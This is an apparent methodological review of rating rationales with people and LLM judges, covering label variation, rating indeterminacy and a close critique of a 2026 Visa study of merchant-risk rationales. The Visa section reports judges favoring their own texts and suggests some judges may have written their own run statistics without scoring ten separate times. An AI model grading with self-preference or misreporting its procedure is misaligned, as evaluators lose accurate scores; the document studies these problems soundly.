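> You take ramipril and a water tablet. Adding ibuprofen to those two can damage your kidneys. Paracetamol is a safer choice for your back.

A kidney specialist scores the explanation's completeness as 2 out of 5 because it leaves out the man's latest kidney test and how long he would take the drug. The man gives it 5 because it covers what to avoid, why, and what to take instead. The model then writes a technical version that covers the test and how the three drugs act on the kidneys but doesn't name another painkiller. The specialist gives that version 5 and the man gives it 2. Both versions average 3.5, so the average doesn't show that only the first is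 useful to the man.

In generalizability theory, this gap would normally count as error because the two raters favor different texts. Some researchers think that is a mistake when the raters represent audiences with different needs. In their view, averaging the scores hides the disagreement, which is what a hospital most needs to know about.

This argument predates language-model judges. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked online workers which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. The workers all agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed a treatment relation. They disagreed about a sentence describing the wartime use of DDT against typhus-carrying insects while antibiotics were in short supply, from which a careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, though it does not clearly say so. The disagreement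 showed that the sentence was vague, which a majority vote would have hidden. A rationale that divides competent raters may also be vague.

Aroyo and Welty also criticize the usual remedy, which is to write more detailed instructions. In their experience, this removed disagreement without improving the annotations, because it forced people to make choices they did not believe in. Their criticism also applies to rubrics, whose designers rely on precise anchors. If the hospital's rubric required a complete explanation to cite the kidney test, the specialist and the patient would both give the first version a low score, and the hospital would no longer learn that the patient found everything he needed in it.

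*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gave the idea its current name, human label variation. The term covers differences between annotations that are all plausible and excludes errors such as slips of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all be valid. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 and criticize the continued treatment of human disagreement as technical noise.

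Raters often differ about texts that resemble rationales. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ratings of 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. Six people had scored each message from 0 to 4 on how well it explained the reason for the change. All six gave the same score to only 21% of the messages, and on nearly half, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. These figures alone do not show how many of the differences were reasonable.

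### Carelessness, ambiguity and standards

The specialist may have skimmed the explanation. The rubric may also be ambiguous, since "includes all relevant information" could mean the information that justifies the advice or the information a patient needs to follow it. Or the two raters may read the criterion the same way but differ about how much information is enough. Another careful rating would help with carelessness, and separate criteria for justification and practical advice would help with ambiguity, but a difference in standards would remain under any wording.

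Repeated ratings by the same person help to identify carelessness. The hospital could mix the explanation into a new batch a few weeks later and have both people score it again. If the specialist's score moved from 2 to 4, the original gap would mean little. If she gave 2 again and the patient gave 5 again, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation. Suppose each person's repeated scores typically have a standard deviation of 0.5. For two people with the same underlying view, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of

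$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$$

so a gap of 3 points would be more than four times that size. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) cites 2025 work that uses such repeats to separate the sources of label variation.

The method has limits because raters may remember their earlier scores, and someone who always skips the last paragraph will be consistently wrong. A careful rater may also change a score because two scores seem equally defensible, which is a sign of ambiguity. Stable scores don't show whether raters disagree because the rubric is ambiguous or because their standards differ. To find out, the hospital would have to clarify the criterion, have the raters score again, and see whether the gap closed.

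Another check is to ask people for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged how one sentence relates to another, explained their labels, and then reviewed their own and one another's explanations. The study found that errors were often hidden among legitimate differences, so not every minority label should be treated as a valid perspective. But *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found systematic differences in a similar task. Certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or consistently diverged, which random slips would not produce.

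In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) measured ambiguity and disagreement separately in a first round of ratings, then added context to ambiguous items and had people deliberate on items they disagreed about. They tested this on ratings of word-pair similarity and of the toxicity of online comments. In the most uncertain tenth of cases, ambiguity fell by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments, and disagreement fell by 22.2% and 11.2%. In a simulation, giving every item the same remedy reduced one kind of uncertainty but increased the other.

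Some stable differences between raters carry little information about the text. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four experienced clinicians compared pairs of explanations of a clinical model and could call ties. Their agreement was close to chance, with kappas of 0.04, 0.18 and −0.06 on three criteria. The study attributes much of the low agreement to personal thresholds for calling a tie. When two clinicians both picked a winner on the first criterion, they agreed 68% of the time. A habit of calling ties is closer to rater severity than to a view about what makes a good explanation.

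### Asking for every acceptable rating

A rater may find more than one score reasonable, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They compare the usual "forced choice", in which the rater has to pick one score and cannot report the others, with a "response set", in which the rater marks every option that seems reasonable. With a response set, the specialist might mark 2 and 3 for the first explanation, while the patient marks 4 and 5.

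Their method is easiest to follow with a yes/no question, such as whether an explanation is complete. Let *p* be the share of raters who choose "yes" when they have to pick one answer. Let β be the share of those who choose "no" but would also accept "yes". The share who accept "yes" is then

$$a = p + \beta(1-p)$$

In this invented comparison, each judge answers many times in both formats.

| | Chooses "yes" | Of those choosing "no", also accepts "yes" | Accepts "yes" overall |
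|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Judge A | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Judge B | 20% | 60% | 68% |

Judge A matches people's forced choices exactly, so an ordinary validation study would select it. But if the hospital releases explanations that at least half of raters accept as complete, it would release this one based on people's ratings or Judge B's, and block it based on Judge A's. Guerdan and colleagues therefore measure the average squared difference between the share of people who accept each option and the judge's corresponding share.

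They tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, checking whether each judge would filter out the same texts as people would and how well it estimated the share of texts with a certain property. Judges selected with forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In an example on the project's code page, the best judge, o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choice.

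An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gives more detail on eight judges. When they rated the fluency of summaries, β ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53, so the judges resolved doubtful cases very differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one standard measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

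These results depend on an assumption about people, because the datasets contained only their forced choices and the researchers constructed the response sets by trying a range of values for β. In the earlier version, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Nobody knows whether β would be higher than that for people who rate rationales. Finding out may not take much work, since about 100 items rated in both formats were enough to estimate β and recover most of the benefit. The method also needs a limited number of options, so it would suit a five-point scale better than a score from 1 to 100.

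### What to report in place of a mean

Plank asks researchers to release every annotator's ratings and to compare models with the whole distribution of human ratings as well as the most common label. A distribution can show differences that an average hides. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel rated the completeness of replies to people with cancer. These are the ratings for messages about patient education.

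| Completeness | Physicians' replies | Chatbot's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Not or slightly complete | 15.7% | 5.2% |
| Moderately complete | 51.4% | 62.7% |
| Mostly complete | 21.7% | 26.3% |
| Fully complete | 11.2% | 5.8% |

On a scale from 1 to 5, both columns average about 3.3, and the study found no significant difference in completeness. But the physicians' replies received about twice the share of top ratings and three times the share of poor ones. Because the table combines many replies, it cannot show whether patients disagreed about the same reply or the replies varied in quality. Telling these apart would require a distribution of ratings for each reply, from many raters. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the pattern of answers stabilized only with at least 15 people per sentence.

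Results by rater group can show which audience a text suits. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) asked ten people to rate simplified answers about diabetes. The mean rating for ease of understanding was 4.78 out of 5 among people without a medical background and 3.50 among people with one. The overall mean of 4.76 doesn't show this gap. Because it is so close to 4.78, it also implies that nearly all the ratings came from people without a medical background, so the 3.50 is very uncertain.

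*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) gives a much larger example, in which three experts and five online workers had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. A judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the workers'. Each worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the other four, so the workers were not answering at random. Using a judge 64 times as large raised agreement with the experts but not with the workers, and the experts' average predicted the workers' ratings no better than the judge did. Reporting "agreement with humans" therefore means little here unless the researcher says which group of raters was used.

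The workers may not have had an equally good standard for summaries. Their ratings varied with the news article but did not differ detectably between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries, so the workers may have been rating something else. The experts had seen one another's scores before a second round of rating. Narayanan does not identify the cause of the split or claim that either group was right.

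Studies can also give each group of raters different criteria. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians scored medical answers for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, while ten laypeople scored the same answers for trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on them. For the painkiller explanation, a report could give each group's acceptable set, 2–3 for the specialist and 4–5 for the patient. A reader could not tell from the mean of 3.5 that these sets do not overlap.

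He and colleagues recommend grouping results by how much people agreed on each item, but a judge can appear to beat people on contested items without being better. Researchers usually compare the judge with the median of several people's ratings, which is less noisy than the individual ratings they use to measure human agreement. They also choose the contested items because those same people disagreed on them. When He and colleagues replaced the judge with a person who had played no part in choosing the items, that person showed the same apparent advantage on contested code summaries.

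### Facts and decisions

Some criteria have right answers. If the explanation had said that ibuprofen was safe with the man's other drugs, it would have been wrong even if every rater accepted it. Aroyo and Welty claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, which is hard to believe about drug interactions. Plank is more moderate and accepts a single truth for questions on which people strongly agree, such as the capital of Italy.

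Disagreement can still be useful when there is a right answer, because it shows where someone should check. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different levels of expertise looked for factual errors in advice about medicines. The beginner reported errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. All three nearly always preferred the physicians' answers, so their preferences alone would not have shown how much they disagreed about the facts. The proper response is to look up the facts rather than accept all three verdicts.

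The same distinction applies to differences between audiences. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, physicians and patients rated answers about inflammatory bowel disease. Both groups found ChatGPT's answers more complete than doctors' answers, unlike the audiences in the painkiller example, who disagreed about completeness. They disagreed about accuracy, with physicians favoring the doctors' answers and patients slightly favoring ChatGPT's. The patients' ratings are evidence of what they believe, but the hospital should judge accuracy by the medical facts.

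A more practical objection is that decisions need one number. The hospital has to send the explanation or withhold it, and a company that ranks models needs an order. Guerdan and colleagues reply that a cutoff, which the evaluator should choose openly, can turn acceptable sets into a decision. The hospital might send an explanation if 80% of patients accept a completeness score of 4 or more and a specialist finds no factual error. Averaging also applies a rule, since it lets a specialist's high score make up for a patient's low one.

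This reply makes the choice visible but does not settle it. In the yes/no example, 70% of people accepted the explanation as complete, so it passes at a 50% cutoff and fails at an 80% cutoff. The right cutoff depends on how much harm an incomplete explanation could do, which the ratings don't measure.

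## A study of merchant-risk rationales examined in full

The Visa study of February 2026 used most of the methods described so far. Wang and colleagues had a rubric with anchors, repeated scoring, five judges, a panel of experts, and real payment data to check against. They also published the rationales, the prompts and the average score for every criterion, so anyone can redo much of the arithmetic.

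Card networks sort merchants into more than 800 categories, each with a four-digit code, such as 5411 for grocery stores. Some categories have far more fraud and disputes than others. Five models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Perplexity Sonar) described five levels of risk, from very low to very high, and named three typical categories for each. Every description had to cover five topics: the stability of the business, regulation, fraud, returns, and chargebacks, which are card payments the bank takes back from the merchant after a customer disputes them. The models had a public list of category names but no transaction data.

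Each model therefore wrote five short paragraphs. The judges scored a model's five paragraphs together, so the study has only five texts to compare.

### The rubric and the scores

Four of the five criteria have anchors.

| Criterion | 0–3 | 4–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrong concepts | Partly correct, two or more key drivers of risk missing | Mostly correct, at most one nuance missing | Fully matches how the categories behave |
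| Rationale quality | Unclear | Understandable but shallow | Clear and structured | Polished and professional |
| Consistency across levels | Contradictory | Some inconsistency | Mostly smooth progression | Precise and logical progression |
| Practical applicability | Too vague | Some use | Useful for classifying merchants | Strong operational value |

For completeness, a text earns one point for each of the five topics at each of the five levels, and the judge converts the points, out of 25, to a score out of 10. The total score is the mean of the five criterion scores. Anyone with the text can check the completeness count, but anchors such as "polished" and "strong operational value" leave a lot to the judge's taste.

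Every judge scored all five texts, including its own, under two conditions. In one, the judge saw which model had written each text. In the other, the models were labelled "Expert 1" to "Expert 5". These are the totals with the model names shown. The averages in the last column and in the row for all judges were calculated from the published totals.

| Judge | GPT-5.1's text | Gemini's text | Grok's text | Claude's text | Perplexity's text | Average |
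|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | 8.48 | 8.30 | 9.02 | 8.42 | 8.60 |
| Gemini | 9.32 | 9.34 | 8.76 | 9.68 | 7.96 | 9.01 |
| Grok | 9.16 | 8.64 | 9.08 | 9.36 | 8.76 | 9.00 |
| Claude | 8.80 | 8.58 | 8.32 | 9.08 | 8.10 | 8.58 |
| Perplexity | 9.26 | 8.58 | 8.10 | 9.52 | 8.52 | 8.80 |
| All judges | 9.07 | 8.72 | 8.51 | 9.33 | 8.35 | 8.80 |
| 26 experts | 8.81 | 8.20 | 8.05 | 8.88 | 7.73 | 8.33 |

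The judges scored the texts 0.46 points higher than the experts did. Self-promotion explains little of this gap, which is still 0.42 without the five self-scores. The judges and the experts ranked the five texts in the same order, and the judges' ranking stayed the same when the names were hidden. This is a good result for rubric scoring, because two random rankings of five texts would match only 1 time in 120. Part of the order could still be luck, since the experts' averages for Claude and GPT-5.1 differ by only 0.07.

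### Whether the judges did ten separate runs

Wang and colleagues report a mean and standard deviation over ten runs for every score, but they describe the runs in two ways that don't match. For each judge and each text, their algorithm sets the temperature to 0.7, generates one evaluation, stores the scores and repeats this ten times. A program then calculates the mean and standard deviation.

The printed prompt instructs the judge to run "10 independent Monte-Carlo evaluation runs" on each text at a temperature of 0.7 and to calculate the means and deviations itself. Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity from repeated random samples. The required output has no place for the ten individual scores, so a judge could write "9.0 ± 0.26" without scoring the text ten times. The researchers may have used a different prompt inside their loop, but the paper leaves this unclear.

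The difference matters because runs inside one response are not independent. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) distinguishes parallel sampling, in which no sample can affect another, from listing several outputs in one pass, where each output depends on the earlier ones. Separate runs are also easy to get. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), a single request to the model's server returns eight independent completions, and the researchers average their scores.

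A model can produce a list that matches a distribution without drawing any of the items at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models for random numbers and choices, either one per request or many in a single response. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the Visa judges, answered 47 in all 200 separate requests for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When asked for 20 draws from a stated distribution in a single response, it matched the distribution almost perfectly. GPT-4o's lists showed how such a match can arise. Ten lists for the same task had nearly the same items in the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.96, and the coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model constructs one sequence with the right proportions.

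*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) also found a large gap between the two procedures. The best model produced valid samples for 40% of the distributions tested when it wrote them in one batch, but 10 of 11 models failed on every distribution when each number came from a separate request. Neither study involved grading. If the same thing happens when models grade, a judge that reports its own ten runs would give a plausible-looking deviation, but its real spread could be much smaller or larger.

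Temperature raises a related problem, because users set it in the request to the server and can't change it by writing a value in the prompt. Some models don't accept the setting. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that only the default temperature of 1 is supported, and the suggested fix for GPT-5 mini is to leave the setting out. This may not apply to GPT-5.1, but it is a reason to see the exact requests the Visa researchers sent.

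### Figures that do not fit the procedure

The published tables contain some figures that a simple loop would not produce. The clearest is GPT-5.1's total for Claude's text. The five criterion means are 9.0, 9.2, 9.1, 9.8 and 9.0, so the total should be

$$\frac{9.0 + 9.2 + 9.1 + 9.8 + 9.0}{5} = 9.22$$

The paper prints 9.02, both in the table and in its worked example. The number of runs makes no difference, because the mean of ten totals always equals the mean of the five criterion means. Rounding could explain a gap of at most 0.05. Two more of the 25 totals with names shown have a similar mismatch. Claude's total for GPT-5.1 is 8.80, but the criterion means average 9.00. Perplexity's total for Gemini is 8.58, but the criterion means average 8.18.

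Such errors carry into the study's conclusions. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of showing the author's name with GPT-5.1's total for Claude, which rose from 8.90 with the name hidden to 9.02 with it shown. With the recomputed total, the increase would be 0.32 instead of 0.12.

The standard deviations are also odd. In the table of Claude's scores with names shown, several criteria have a mean of exactly 8.8, but some have a deviation of 0.40 and others 0.42. If Claude gave whole-number scores, each of these results must come from eight 9s and two 8s, so a single program would have given them all the same deviation. Dividing the sum of squared distances by nine, as the algorithm does, gives 0.42, while dividing by ten gives 0.40.

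GPT-5.1's completeness score for Claude's text, 9.8 ± 0.07, is also impossible if the judge counted in whole points. Each point is worth 0.4 on the ten-point scale, so ten scores with a mean of 9.8 would have a deviation of at least 0.2.

These oddities are consistent with the judges having written down their own statistics, but they don't prove it. The judges may instead have given fractions of a point, or someone may have miscopied the results. Publishing the individual scores from every run would settle the question.

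### What the consensus measure adds

The study's main claim is about how models score themselves. Wang and colleagues take the score a model gives its own text and subtract the average of the other four judges' scores for that text. GPT-5.1 gave its own text 8.80 and the other judges averaged 9.135, a deviation of about −0.33. Claude's deviation is −0.31, Perplexity's +0.21, Grok's +0.71 and Gemini's +0.77.

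Wang and colleagues present the exclusion of the judge's own score as essential for isolating genuine bias from differences in how judges use the scale. But leaving a judge out only multiplies its deviation by a constant. Let *s* be the judge's score, *m* the mean of all *n* judges, and *m′* the mean of the others. The scores of all the judges add up to *nm*, so

$$m' = \frac{nm - s}{n-1}$$

and therefore

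$$s - m' = \frac{(n-1)s - nm + s}{n-1} = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(s - m)$$

With five judges the factor is 1.25, so GPT-5.1's deviation of −0.268 from the mean of all five becomes −0.335. The paper's proofs contain this factor, and the authors are right that the ordinary mean gives deviations 20% smaller. But a constant factor cannot change which judge looks most biased, turn a positive bias into a negative one, or separate a strict judge from a self-critical one. For example, a judge that takes half a point off every text gets a deviation of −0.5 for its own text, even though it treats that text like all the others.

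Earlier work also compared a judge with a group of models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference as the judge's score for its own responses minus a consensus score from several models.

### Self-scores after removing severity

The published table is enough to estimate each judge's severity and remove it. The calculation takes the judge's score for its own text minus the mean score from all five judges for that text. It then subtracts the judge's usual deviation, which is its average over all five texts minus the average of the whole table. Claude's average is 8.58 and the overall average is 8.80, so Claude scores texts about 0.22 lower than the average judge. It scored its own text 0.25 below that text's mean, which leaves −0.03 after the correction.

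| Model | Published deviation | Deviation from the mean of all five | General tendency | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 | −0.27 | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Gemini | +0.77 | +0.62 | +0.21 | +0.40 |
| Grok | +0.71 | +0.57 | +0.20 | +0.37 |
| Claude | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Perplexity | +0.21 | +0.17 | 0.00 | +0.17 |

The last three columns are calculated from the published totals, each rounded separately. GPT-5.1's and Claude's negative effects nearly disappear, while Gemini's and Grok's positive ones remain large. Wang and colleagues noticed that Claude was also strict with GPT-5.1's text, and they describe self-scoring as part of a judge's general style. But they also compare the low self-scores to imposter syndrome and suggest that they may come from training that teaches models to criticize their own work. General strictness explains most of the low self-scores,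 especially Claude's.

However, the subtraction also removes part of any real self-criticism, because a judge that scores itself low lowers its own average and so looks more severe. One remedy is to estimate severity and text quality only from the 20 scores that judges gave to other models' texts, then compare each self-score with the score those estimates predict. The three totals that don't match their criteria also affect the answer.

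| Model | Simple method, printed totals | Simple method, recomputed totals | Self-scores left out, printed totals | Self-scores left out, recomputed totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.19 | −0.33 |
| Gemini | +0.40 | +0.48 | +0.60 | +0.73 |
| Grok | +0.37 | +0.37 | +0.54 | +0.54 |
| Claude | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| Perplexity | +0.17 | +0.25 | +0.21 | +0.35 |

Gemini and Grok favor their own texts under every method. GPT-5.1 and Claude score their own texts lower than expected under every method, but the size of the effect varies too much to tell from the table whether they are noticeably hard on themselves. Each model has only one self-score in each condition, and judges also disagreed strongly about texts they hadn't written. Under the simple method with the printed totals, Gemini scored Perplexity's text 0.61 points lower than Gemini's general tendency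 and the text's average would predict, which is a bigger departure than any of the self-scores.

A larger study shows what a better test would require. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 responses from nine models, had three trained people score each one, and used the same nine models as judges. Leaving out some terms, their model of a judge's score is

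$$\text{score} = \delta + \beta S + \gamma \cdot \text{own} + \text{error}$$

where *S* is the human score, δ is the judge's leniency, β is how closely its scores follow the human ones, and "own" is 1 for the judge's own responses and 0 for others. Self-bias is γ. In one of their simulations, δ is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so a response of quality 0.5 gets 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did. Without *S*, a judge that writes better responses than its rivals looks biased when it says so.

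Spiliopoulou and colleagues found positive self-bias in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in two older Claude models, and significant negative self-bias in Llama 3 8B. The Llama result came out five months before the paper in which Wang and colleagues say earlier work had not identified negative self-evaluation. Their narrower claim to have the first figures for negative bias in frontier models may still hold, because Llama 3 8B is a small model.

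The Visa data allow a rough comparison of this kind, with the experts' scores as the measure of quality. GPT-5.1 scored the other four texts 0.34 above the experts on average and its own text 0.01 below them, a difference of −0.35. Claude scored the others 0.25 above the experts and its own text 0.20 above, a difference of −0.05. GPT-5.1 may therefore be biased against its own text, although the five judges' average score was also closer to the experts' score for that text than for any other.

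### Hiding the names

Wang and colleagues report that the deviations were 25.8% smaller on average when the judges did not know who had written the texts, but each kept its sign. They conclude that a judge's tendencies persist without model names and are stronger when the names are shown.

Claude's deviation had the largest reduction, 48.4%, shrinking from −0.31 to −0.16. Claude gave its own text 9.08 in both conditions, so the deviation shrank only because the other judges gave Claude's text lower scores. Grok's deviation also shrank, although Grok scored itself slightly higher with the names hidden (9.12, up from 9.08). When severity is removed by the simple method, only Grok's effect clearly falls, from +0.37 to +0.22. The other four effects are about as large as before, or larger.

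The evidence that names strengthen self-bias is therefore weak. There is better evidence, at least for Gemini, that the bias persists without them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a model applies the same standards to all the texts or recognizes its own style. The order of the texts may matter too. In the printed prompt, the judge evaluates all five texts in one conversation, starting with GPT-5.1 and ending with Perplexity, and the numbered experts follow the same order. Any effect of position would therefore look like a difference between models.

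### The expert panel

The 26 experts came from a major payment network and included research scientists and business staff who work on payment risk. They did not know which model had written which text. For each text, the standard deviation between experts was 0.67 to 0.88 points, so the average of their 26 scores is fairly precise, with a standard error of about 0.15 points.

The paper also mentions that most of the panel found the models impressive both at writing rationales and "in providing judgment scores", so the experts must have seen or heard about the judges' scores at some point. If that happened before they gave their own scores, it could have brought their scores closer to the judges'.

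Wang and colleagues argue that the models with negative self-bias are realistic, because their self-scores come closest to the experts' scores. GPT-5.1's self-score is within 0.01 of the experts' average, while Gemini's is 1.14 above it and Grok's is 1.03 above. But the experts generally gave lower scores than the judges did, so any strict judge will tend to come closer to them, and GPT-5.1 and Claude were the two strictest judges on average. GPT-5.1 also matched the experts less closely on Perplexity's text, which it scored 0.69 above them, so its close match on its own text does not extend to other models' text.

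Subtracting 0.46 from the judges' scores would not work well either, because their average excess ranges from 0.26 on GPT-5.1's text to 0.62 on Perplexity's. Five texts from one task are too few to predict the excess on the next batch of rationales.

### Completeness near the ceiling

With names shown, 13 of the 25 average completeness scores are 10.0 and nine more are at least 9.2, so the criterion hardly separates the rationales. This is unsurprising, because the models were told in the writing prompt to cover the same five topics that the judges counted.

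The three lower scores all came from Perplexity, which gave Gemini's text 7.4, Grok's 7.8 and its own 8.0. The first two are miscounts, because Gemini's and Grok's printed texts cover stability, regulation, fraud, returns and chargebacks at all five levels, which earns the full 25 points. Perplexity's own paragraph on low-risk merchants never mentions chargebacks, and its paragraph on medium risk mentions only "customer dispute", so a fair count for its text is 23 or 24 points, or 9.2 to 9.6. The other four judges all gave it average scores in that range.

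When the model names were hidden, Perplexity's completeness scores for Gemini and Grok rose to 8.9 and 9.0, and its score for Claude fell from 10.0 to 9.5. The counts should have stayed the same because the texts had not changed.

### The transaction data

The last test uses payment records from 2021 to 2024. For each of the 39 merchant categories the models had named, Wang and colleagues combined measures of fraud, chargebacks, returns, refunds and reversals into one risk score. They then used Spearman correlation to measure how closely the ranking of categories by this score agreed with the ranking by each model's assigned risk levels.

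| Model | Correlation with the risk score | Rank by correlation | Rank by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.77 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini | 0.69 | 2 | 3 |
| Grok | 0.61 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.56 | 4 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 0.49 | 5 | 5 |

All the results except Perplexity's are statistically significant. The models' output clearly reflects some knowledge of merchant risk, even though the models were given only category names.

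The differences between the models are much less certain. Each correlation is based on the 15 categories that the model chose, three for each level. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.9 for Claude and from about 0 to 0.8 for Perplexity. The models also chose different categories, so one could do better by choosing easier cases. Wang and colleagues say that higher ratings predict a closer match with the transaction data, but they compared only five models, and GPT-5.1 ranked second with the experts and fourth in matching the transaction data.

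More importantly for anyone rating rationales, the test checks only how a model classified merchants such as grocery stores, not the reasons it gave. The combined risk score also includes no measure of regulation, a topic every rationale had to cover.

All five models put grocery stores at the lowest level of risk, but Perplexity describes the merchants at that level as working in "highly regulated industries", while Gemini describes them as having "minimal regulatory exposure from a payments standpoint". Both descriptions may be defensible, but they are different reasons for the same rating, and both models receive the same credit when their ratings are compared with the transaction data. The data also cannot show whether either reason influenced the model's choice, which is a question of faithfulness.

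## Do several criteria measure several things?

The total score in the Visa study is the mean of five criterion scores. Averaging them makes most sense if each one measures something the others don't. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes this assumption in its definition of a rubric, whose criteria should be "mutually independent units". But a judge may score a rationale high on all five criteria because of one favorable overall impression. A rubric with five distinct criteria can also miss the quality that matters most.

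### Reviewing the criteria

A designer can check the criteria before any judge uses them. Educational researchers have long asked panels of experts whether each criterion is essential to the task. The content validity ratio, which Lawshe proposed in 1975, turns the experts' votes into a number from −1 to 1:

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

Here *N* is the number of experts and *n*ₑ is the number who call the criterion essential. If four of five experts on the refund shop's policy say a rationale must mention proof of purchase, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5, or 0.6. If only one thinks a friendly tone is essential, the ratio is −0.6.

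*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies this ratio to rubrics for language models, using simulated experts. GPT-5.5 invents five specialists for each task and votes on their behalf. For a task about heart patients in ambulances, the specialists included a medical director, a paramedic and a cardiologist.

Votes on individual criteria cannot show that a criterion is missing. The simulated experts therefore also propose objectives for the task and rate from 0 to 3 how well each criterion matches each objective. The researchers then compare each objective's importance with its share of the rubric's points. A refund rubric with most of its points on prose style would do badly on this check, because stating the policy correctly would earn almost no points.

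A lenient panel might approve any criterion that sounds sensible. To detect this, Aich and colleagues also have the panel rate 12 control items: three good criteria, three from a neighboring field, three generic statements about quality and three unrelated to the task. The rubric's own criteria should score clearly higher than the neighboring-field and generic items. For the refund shop, a neighboring-field item might be a rule about warranty repairs, and a generic one might be "the response is thorough and professional".

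The panel's votes also provide a check on the weights. In 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts, the panel tended to consider the more heavily weighted criteria less essential. A response could fail the most important requirement in such a rubric and still get a good score. But the panel was a model, so some of these disagreements may be its mistakes.

To test the measures, the researchers had another model damage 60 rubrics in known ways, such as by duplicating, merging or deleting criteria, to produce 720 damaged versions. A simple classifier used the changes in 17 measures to identify the kind of damage, and was right 75.0% of the time in the main test. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics directly, was right 56.7% of the time and recognized only 18% of the undamaged ones. The comparison favors the classifier because it knew how each measure had changed from the original rubric,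 which a designer with only one rubric would not know.

Raising these numbers may not improve a rubric. Merging several criteria into one increased a measure of their average relevance, but a merged criterion is harder to score and interpret.

Even a criterion that experts consider essential may be only weakly related to the outcome that the rubric's users care about. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) recommends comparing each criterion with a real outcome. In its data, scores for how well a sales assistant remembered the conversation had almost no correlation (0.018) with whether the conversation led to a conversion, such as a sale. The paper argues that the judge measured memory well enough, but that memory did not affect sales. For rationales, a comparable outcome would be whether clerks catch more wrong decisions.

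### Testing the scores

The same judge can produce good scores with one rubric and bad ones with another. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) give an example in *PReMISE* that is similar to the refund shop. If a rubric asks only for a "helpful, factual, and clear" reply, a judge may reward a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return window when the policy allows 30 days. Roy and colleagues therefore test the rubric and the judge together.

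| Check | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Structure | Three models vote on whether each criterion covers a single behavior, is free of contradictions, can be judged from the conversation, describes high and low scores concretely, and makes clear when it applies |
| Reliability | Compare scores from different judges, from repeated runs, and from reworded versions of the rubric |
| Fit with preferences | See how well a judge that uses the rubric predicts which of two responses people preferred |
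| Resistance to gaming | Have a model write responses that should score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, and count how many succeed |

Roy and colleagues applied these checks to rubrics that six methods, including their own, produced for general chatbot responses. No method came first on every check. The method most stable under rewording had an average rank correlation of .70 between scores from the original rubric and scores from paraphrases of it. An average can hide an unstable criterion. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) varied the prompts for judges of chatbot conversations and found reliabilities of .70 to .87 for naturalness, coherence and engagingness, but only .34 to .53 for understandability. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that even perfectly stable verdicts can be wrong.

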